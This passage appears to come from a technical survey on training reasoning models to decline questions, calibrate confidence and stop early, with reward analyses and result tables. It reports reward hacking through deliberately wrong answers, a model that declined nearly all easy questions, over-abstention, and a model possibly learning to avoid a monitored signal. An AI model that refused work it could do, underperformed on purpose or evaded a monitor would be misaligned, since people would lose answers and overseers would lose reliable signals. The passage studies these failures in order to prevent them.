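Leaving aside the reward's terms for format, consistency and length, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Declining earns 1 if information is missing and −1 if it is not. Let u be the chance that information is missing, and p the chance of solving the question if nothing is missing. Declining earns 2u − 1 on average and answering earns (1 − u)p, so the model should decline when u is above (1 + p)/(2 + p), which is between 50% and 67%. If nothing is missing but the model has no idea how to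 solve the problem, guessing earns 0 and declining earns −1. The model therefore learns to decline questions with missing information and to guess on hard ones.

| Model and method | Flawed questions declined | Tokens, flawed questions | Answerable questions right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek 14B, original | 18.6% | 2,606 | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek 14B, instructions only | 52.7% | 715 | 89.1% |
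| DeepSeek 14B, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.5% | 349 | 86.8% |
| Qwen 30B, original | 21.1% | 2,839 | 97.5% |
| Qwen 30B, instructions only | 65.8% | 960 | 94.0% |
| Qwen 30B, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.4% | 343 | 93.4% |

After training, both models declined more than 99% of the flawed questions in which they noticed a gap. But the Qwen model noticed a gap in only 73% of all flawed questions, about the same share as with instructions alone, so for that model the added benefit of training was mostly that it used fewer tokens.

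The loss on answerable questions is small compared with the gain on flawed ones. At λ = 1 and r = 0.2, Judge-Then-Solve raises the DeepSeek model's average score if more than about 1% of questions are flawed, and the Qwen model's if more than about 3% are, even without counting the tokens it saves.

Neither method checks whether the model can say what is missing. *Abstain-R1* (2026) gives a reward of 0.3 for declining an unanswerable question and the full 1 if the reply also correctly identifies the missing information.

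### Training confidence instead of the decision

A developer can also train the model to answer every question and give a confidence estimate with each answer, then apply the threshold after training. Changing λ then doesn't require training another model.

The obvious reward is a score for accurate confidence, such as 1 − (Y − c)², where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Used alone, this score can reward a model for deliberately answering wrongly. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence earns 0.76 on average, but it can earn 1 by giving a wrong answer and reporting 0%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, trained with this score alone, declined 98.8% of mathematics questions, including nearly all the easy ones, compared with 3.1%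 before training.

Adding 1 for a right answer closes the loophole. A model that is right with probability p and reports p then earns, on average,

p + 1 − p(1 − p) = 1 + p².

A deliberate error still earns 1, so an honest attempt is better whenever p is above 0. Under this reward, a weak model never gains by not trying, which is why Che and colleagues recommend this combination over a penalty.

*Scaling with Confidence* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents C3RL, which uses a simpler confidence score. The model outputs its confidence as a number from 1 to 10. It earns a bonus if it is right with confidence above 5 or wrong with confidence of 5 or less, and loses the same amount otherwise. A further term rewards the model for solving a question that the original model failed in all ten tries, and penalizes it for failing one that the original model always got right. The table gives averages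 over three sets of text questions.

| Reward | Qwen 7B accuracy | Qwen 7B calibration error | Llama 3B accuracy | Llama 3B calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers only | 65.3% | 0.300 | 48.9% | 0.380 |
| Confidence score only | 56.6% | 0.117 | 23.3% | 0.081 |
| Right answers and confidence score | 64.4% | 0.163 | 46.7% | 0.112 |
| C3RL | 64.5% | 0.107 | 50.1% | 0.159 |

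Training on right answers alone left both models badly overconfident. Training on confidence alone cut the Llama model's accuracy from 44% to 23%. The two rewards that combined right answers and confidence kept accuracy high, but neither led to better calibration than the other on both models.

C3RL's bonus depends only on whether the stated confidence is above or below 5, so it doesn't teach the model to distinguish 70% from 95%. The stated confidence would have to be recalibrated for a policy with a high threshold. Yang and colleagues use the confidence to stop repeated sampling early, which requires good ranking more than exact probabilities.

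There is some evidence for training the decision directly. On MATH, Mohamadi and colleagues compared their penalized versions with a model trained on right answers and confidence together. Both did equally well when errors carried no penalty, but the penalized versions scored higher at every other penalty, especially the large ones. The model was already right on almost 90% of problems, so it was unlikely to lose much practice at answering.

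### Choosing by reason, skill and cap

How to train a model to decline depends mostly on why it should decline. When a question lacks necessary information, the evidence favors training the model to decline, because it can then stop within a few hundred tokens and loses little accuracy. Calibration on ordinary problems does not replace this training, because an answer built on an invented value, as in the payphone question, may contain few surprising tokens. Chen and Li's tests contained no questions with missing information, and Gu and colleagues' reward gives no credit for declining hard questions, so a system that faces both types of question needs both kinds of training or a separate check.

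For hard questions, whether to use a penalty depends on the model's starting skill. A penalty is fairly safe if the model's accuracy already exceeds the one-shot threshold on most of its training problems, as in the MATH tests at λ = 1. An average above the threshold is not enough, because attempts can still lose points on the hardest problems, where the model has the most to learn. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for declining while keeping λ at 1. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) reports that its models had trouble exploring on open-ended tasks.

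The token cap also affects the result. The table shows scores for Qwen3-8B at λ = 1 and r = 0. The middle columns show the untrained model's scores, first with unfinished chains counted as declined and then with forced answers.

| Problems and cap | Untrained, not forced | Untrained, forced | Tail-CRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAPO, 4,000 | 7.2 | 18.0 | 26.8 |
| DAPO, 8,000 | 34.6 | 38.6 | 33.2 |
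| Omni-MATH, 4,000 | 8.3 | 4.0 | 10.8 |
| Omni-MATH, 8,000 | 12.7 | −0.3 | 11.5 |

Tail-CRC was best at the tighter cap, which Chen and Li also used in training. At the 8,000-token cap, the untrained model scored higher than Tail-CRC on both sets, partly because the 6.5% limit can be stricter than λ = 1 requires. A cutoff chosen to maximize the score might therefore do better. On Omni-MATH at this cap, the model trained with a penalty of 1 also kept 4 points more right answers than Tail-CRC when both used the same calibration method.

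The number of chains that finish, rather than the number of tokens, is probably what matters. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the smaller Qwen3.5-4B still ran out on more than 90% of problems. In that setting, Tail-CRC scored 51.3 on DAPO, compared with 27.0 for the untrained model with forcing and 6.6 without it.

### What a hybrid would need

Tail-CRC saves no tokens on the questions it declines. On Omni-MATH at 4,000 tokens, it withheld answers to 37% of problems, each time after the model had written a full reasoning chain and an answer. The simplest way to save some of those tokens is to freeze the trained solver and add a policy that can decline partway through. This requires no penalty in training, so the solver loses no practice at solving problems.

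Training the model to quit early by itself would require a way for it to decline during the chain. Davidov and colleagues represent declining as a special token that the model can output at any point, ending the chain with a fixed reward. The original model gives this token zero probability, so the usual penalty for diverging from that model is undefined. They therefore calculate the penalty only over the other tokens.

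The reward would also have to favor declining early over declining late, and declining at all over running out of tokens. With r = 0.2 and a penalty of 0.02 per thousand tokens, declining after 1,000 tokens earns 0.18, declining after 4,000 earns 0.12, and reaching a 4,000-token cap without an answer earns −0.08. But at λ = 1, these values raise the success rate above which attempting a problem earns more than declining it from 50% to at least 60%, which makes starvation more likely. The developer should therefore train for right answers first and add the option to decline later. Some training attempts should still run without that option, so that the model keeps practicing on problems it would otherwise abandon.

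The cutoff for submitting an answer has to be set after all training is finished, because any change to the weights can change both the answers and their surprise scores. Recalibrating the cutoff is cheap when graded problems are available. Chen and Li estimate that running their 8-billion-parameter model on 300 of them costs $0.73.

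## Testing a policy before relying on it

A designer has to test the complete policy on questions that were not used in training or calibration. Chen and Li kept their Omni-MATH test questions separate. They generated every chain before looking at the calibration answers, and fixed every cutoff before looking at the test answers. A designer who changes a cutoff after seeing the test results needs new test questions.

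### Recording outcomes and tokens

For each test question, the records should include:

- the outcome: a right answer, a wrong answer, a decline or no valid answer
- what ended the chain: the upper exit, the lower exit, the token cap or the model itself
- the tokens used for thinking, for forced answers and for the final answer
- the kind of question
- the answer the model gives if its chain runs to the end.

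The last item requires an extra run in which the chain continues past the point where the policy stopped it. Without that run, the designer can't tell whether a question was worth declining.

A policy's total cost should include the tokens used on questions it declines. Chen and Li tested their trained Qwen3-8B solver on 300 LiveCodeBench programming problems. With an 8,000-token cap, it cost 0.356 cents per problem. When it submitted every answer, it got 62.8% of the problems right, at about 0.57 cents per right answer. When a calibrated cutoff rejected some answers, the cost per problem stayed the same but it got only 54.7% of all the problems right, at about 0.65 cents per right answer. Leaving out the cost of the rejected answers would have made the stricter policy look cheaper than it was.

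The token count should also include forced answers. Zhou and colleagues counted 48 tokens for each one when they replayed stopping rules on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A rule that took a vote among these answers used 3,087 tokens per question, more than the 2,808 the model used with its full budget, and accuracy fell from 77.3% to 71.8%. If users are waiting, the designer should also measure time. In Min and colleagues' tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, DEER saved about 22% of tokens but took longer than letting every chain finish.

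### Comparing policies

The best policy often depends on the error cost, so the designer should score each policy at several values of λ. The table shows these scores for the programming problems, in points per 100 questions at r = 0.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | λ = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000-token cap, submit everything | 62.8% | 11.8% | 62.8 | 51.0 | 3.7 | −173.8 |
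| 8,000-token cap, calibrated cutoff | 54.7% | 4.8% | 54.7 | 49.8 | 30.5 | −42.0 |
| 4,000-token cap, no forced answers | 29.7% | 0.0% | 29.7 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 29.7 |

Submitting everything is best at λ = 0 and λ = 1, the cutoff is slightly ahead at λ = 5, and the smaller cap is best at λ = 20. The policy in the bottom row may be less safe than it looks, because a policy with no errors on 300 problems could still have a true wrong-submission rate of 1%. At λ = 20, that rate would lower its score by 20 points.

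A policy that takes its error penalty or accuracy target from the prompt needs a separate test at each setting. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that earlier attempts to train one model for many targets failed to make the model distinguish between them. If the policy works, its accuracy on the questions it answers should reach each stated target.

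Selective accuracy usually rises as a policy declines more, so a fair comparison holds coverage fixed. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares two ways of ranking 614 answers by confidence. At 70% coverage, a ranking that used a probe on hidden states gave 92.6% accuracy, compared with 88.4% for one that used only surface features. At 95% coverage the difference was within noise, as we might expect when each ranking rejects only about 31 answers. Another of the paper's probes did not measurably improve a baseline that included agreement among four sampled answers. But that baseline has to generate all four answers for each question, so the probe could still be the better choice with equal compute.

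A designer can compare two policies that differ in both score and compute by weighing the cost of the compute against the value of a right answer. On DAPO, Chen and Li's calibrated solver with a 4,000-token cap scored 7.8 points less at λ = 1 than the untrained model with an 8,000-token cap and no forced answers, but it used 43% less compute. The solver is therefore the better choice only if running one question under the larger-cap policy costs more than 0.078/0.43, or about 18%, of the value of a right answer.

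Replaying every policy on the same stored chains removes much of the random variation from a comparison. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* compared ten methods this way, across five models and eight benchmarks, and found that none was consistently best. The methods had particular trouble with programming and factual questions, so testing on mathematics alone is not enough. Replay reproduces a policy's live decisions only if the policy leaves the chain unchanged until it stops.

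### Checking each budget separately

Calibration can look perfect overall and be wrong at every budget. Suppose answers with 80% confidence are right 90% of the time at 2,000 tokens and 70% of the time at 8,000. With equal numbers of each, the combined accuracy is 80%. At λ = 3 and r = 0, where the threshold is 75%, the policy would submit the answers at 8,000 tokens although it should decline them. Hiremath and Hiremath's lock-in model predicts this kind of change, because in that model confidence rises with the budget and accuracy does not. Plotting confidence against accuracy separately for each budget would reveal the problem.

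Every plot should cover the same questions, so when a chain finishes early, its answer should carry over to the larger budgets. The spacing of the checks should also stay the same. When Zhou and colleagues forced answers every 512 tokens, they found that 5 of 240 chains had a right answer early but ended wrong. When they forced answers every 256 tokens, they found 7.

The designer can then compare each early answer with the one the full chain would have given. Min and colleagues did this for their own policy. Its fallback ends chains stuck in repetition and submits an answer. In the three models they examined, 53% to 68% of the fallback's answers were wrong and would also have been wrong at the end of the full chain. They conclude that the fallback saves tokens with little risk to accuracy. But at λ = 1 and r = 0, a policy loses points by submitting answers that are wrong more than half the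 time, so the fallback should decline instead.

### What a guarantee covers

Chen and Li limited wrong submissions on Omni-MATH to 6.5% of all questions. At a 4,000-token cap, the calibrated Qwen3-8B solver met this limit, answering 5.8% of questions wrongly and 16.7% correctly, for a net score of 10.8. But it submitted answers to only 22.5% of the questions, so about 26% of its submitted answers were wrong. A user who thought the 6.5% limit applied to submitted answers would expect only about a quarter of the errors they received.

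The limit is a marginal guarantee, which bounds the chance that the policy submits a wrong answer to a question. A conditional guarantee bounds the chance that a submitted answer is wrong. The conditional rate is the marginal rate divided by coverage, so a policy that answers very few questions can meet a strict marginal limit even if most of its answers are wrong.

The marginal rate determines the total penalty for errors, but a user deciding how far to trust an answer needs the conditional rate. Here, submitting the answers scores better than declining every question as long as λ is below 16.7/5.8, or about 2.9.

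Conditional guarantees need many accurate submissions. Suppose a designer chooses among ten cutoffs, wants at most 10% of submitted answers to be wrong, and accepts a 10% chance that the guarantee fails. Split evenly, that allows a 1% chance of failure for each cutoff. If a cutoff's true error rate were 10%, the chance that n submitted answers were all correct would be 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 1% at n = 44. So even with no errors, the calibration set must contain at least 44 submitted answers, which takes about 196 questions at 22.5% coverage. Chen and Li tried to certify 72 combinations of model, cap and error limit on Omni-MATH, and succeeded with only three, all at a limit of 30%.

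Both kinds of guarantee depend on new questions resembling the calibration questions. For the marginal guarantee, the two sets must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probability of any result. This requires the same mix of questions and the same model, prompt, sampling settings, token cap and grading. The tokens in a chain don't have to be independent, and the chains can differ in length. Near-copies of a question should count as one unit, because they tend to succeed or fail together.

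The marginal guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets a designer might have drawn. On the programming problems with a 4,000-token cap, Chen and Li's solver had a wrong-submission rate of 7.3%, above the 6.5% limit. When they split the same 600 problems into calibration and test sets in 2,000 other ways, the average rate was 6.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A single test result slightly above the limit therefore doesn't show that the method has failed.

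### Failures and their signs

| Failure | Visible sign |
| --- | --- |
| Refusing solvable hard questions | Many declined questions come out right in the extra run |
| Quitting before a late recovery | Chains stopped at the lower exit end right more often than the policy predicted |
| Thresholds that no longer fit | Chains grow longer, the mix of exits changes, or wrong submissions rise at the same confidence |
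| Uneven decline rates | Coverage or selective accuracy differs widely between kinds of question |
| Avoiding the monitored signal | The signal improves, but accuracy on graded questions does not |

Models sometimes decline questions that similar models can answer. With an 8,000-token cap, the version of Qwen3-8B that Chen and Li trained with an explicit option to decline declined 43 Omni-MATH problems. The version trained with the same error penalty but without the option got 11 of those right. This doesn't prove that declining was a mistake, because declining all 43 scores better at λ = 1 and r = 0 if the version without the option also got more than 11 of them wrong.

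The share of declined questions that the model would have got wrong also needs a baseline. Davidov and colleagues use this share to check that their policy declines the right questions. Their figures imply that when the policy declined 90% of OlympiadBench problems for Qwen2.5-Math, the model would have got about 62% of those problems wrong. Declining at random would have given 57%.

An overall score can also hide unnecessary declines. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared their trained model with a probe that stops a reasoning chain when the question seems to lack information. Their abstention accuracy was similar, at 83% for the trained model and 79% for the probe, but their over-abstention rates were 18% and 33%. The 1,000 test questions came from the same collection as the training data, which may have favored the trained model.

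The evidence on late recoveries is indirect. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* went back to the last valid step before the error in each failed chain and generated several new continuations from there. In more than 20% of cases, at least one reached the right answer. This shows that recovery was possible, but not how often a single chain recovers after the error. A designer can measure recoveries for a particular policy by letting a random sample of the chains it quits run to the end. If the policy quits 40% of questions with an average of 6,000 tokens left, finishing one in twenty of those chains adds an average of only 120 tokens per question.

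The evidence is stronger that thresholds fail on harder or longer questions. Chen and Li's smaller solver, Qwen3.5-4B, made so few errors on the DAPO calibration problems that its cutoff accepted every valid answer. On Omni-MATH, the same cutoff led to wrong submissions on 9.8% of problems at the 4,000-token cap and 12.8% at the 8,000-token cap, both above the 6.5% limit. Recalibrating on Omni-MATH reduced these rates to 3.7% and 5.8%. Longer chains mainly disrupt the lower exit, as they did in Wang and colleagues' tests, so a designer should track chain length and the use of each exit, since both can be measured before anyone grades an answer.

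Overall figures can hide large differences between kinds of question. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested a single threshold on multiple-choice questions. When the mix of difficulty or subjects changed after calibration, the policy exceeded its error limit in up to 47% of trials. Separate thresholds for groups of questions removed the violations on one benchmark for two models, but lowered coverage by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder benchmark, one of those models declined every question. The method uses a broader group's threshold for any group with fewer than 30 calibration questions.

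A policy can reasonably decline some kinds of questions more often because they are harder. It is a problem if the policy declines one kind more often than another when it is equally likely to answer both correctly. Davidov and colleagues warn that uneven decline rates could give some users worse service, but they did not measure this. No one seems to have published a measurement of it for policies that decline partway through a chain of reasoning.

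A model might also learn to avoid the signal a policy monitors. Suppose a developer rewards a model only for right answers during training, while a rule ends any chain with too many phrases about missing information. Chains with fewer of those phrases have more chances to earn the reward, so the phrases could become rare even when information is missing. No published experiment seems to have tested this with a stopping policy.

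Related experiments show that training can make a confidence signal unreliable. In *Less Data Approximates More* (2026), rewarding a model for its own certainty produced the highest certainty and the lowest accuracy of the several training methods compared. In some runs in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, a model's average stated confidence stayed near 10% for hundreds of steps while its accuracy improved, probably because the model had read a scale of 0 to 100 as 0 to 10. A policy that declined whenever stated confidence was below 60% would have declined almost all of its answers. A designer should check the signal against graded answers after every update, and keep at least one signal out of training for comparison.

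### How many questions to label

To estimate a wrong-submission rate p to within a margin d at 95% confidence, a designer needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

questions. For a rate of 5% and a margin of 2 points, this is 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0004, or about 450. Halving the margin to 1 point raises the number to about 1,800. These questions must be separate from the ones used for calibration, and all of them count, including those the policy declines. Only the submitted answers need grading for this estimate, but judging the declines requires grading the extra runs too.

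If a policy makes wrong submissions on 5% of 450 test questions, its true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 7%. We can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5% only if the policy makes at most 14 wrong submissions on the 450 questions, or about 3%.

Estimating the conditional rate takes far more questions. If about 26% of submitted answers are wrong, as on Omni-MATH, estimating that share to within 2 points takes about 1,850 submitted answers, or more than 8,000 questions at 22.5% coverage. A margin of 5 points would still take about 1,300 questions.

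The formula assumes independent questions, so ten chains on each of 45 questions cannot replace 450 separate questions. The 614 answers in the looped-model comparison came from only 201 questions. A designer who wants the same precision for each of five kinds of question needs about 450 of each, or 2,250 in total. Running that many would cost about $5.50 at the generation cost Chen and Li report for their 8-billion-parameter model. Reliable answers to grade against may be much harder to get, especially for open-ended questions.
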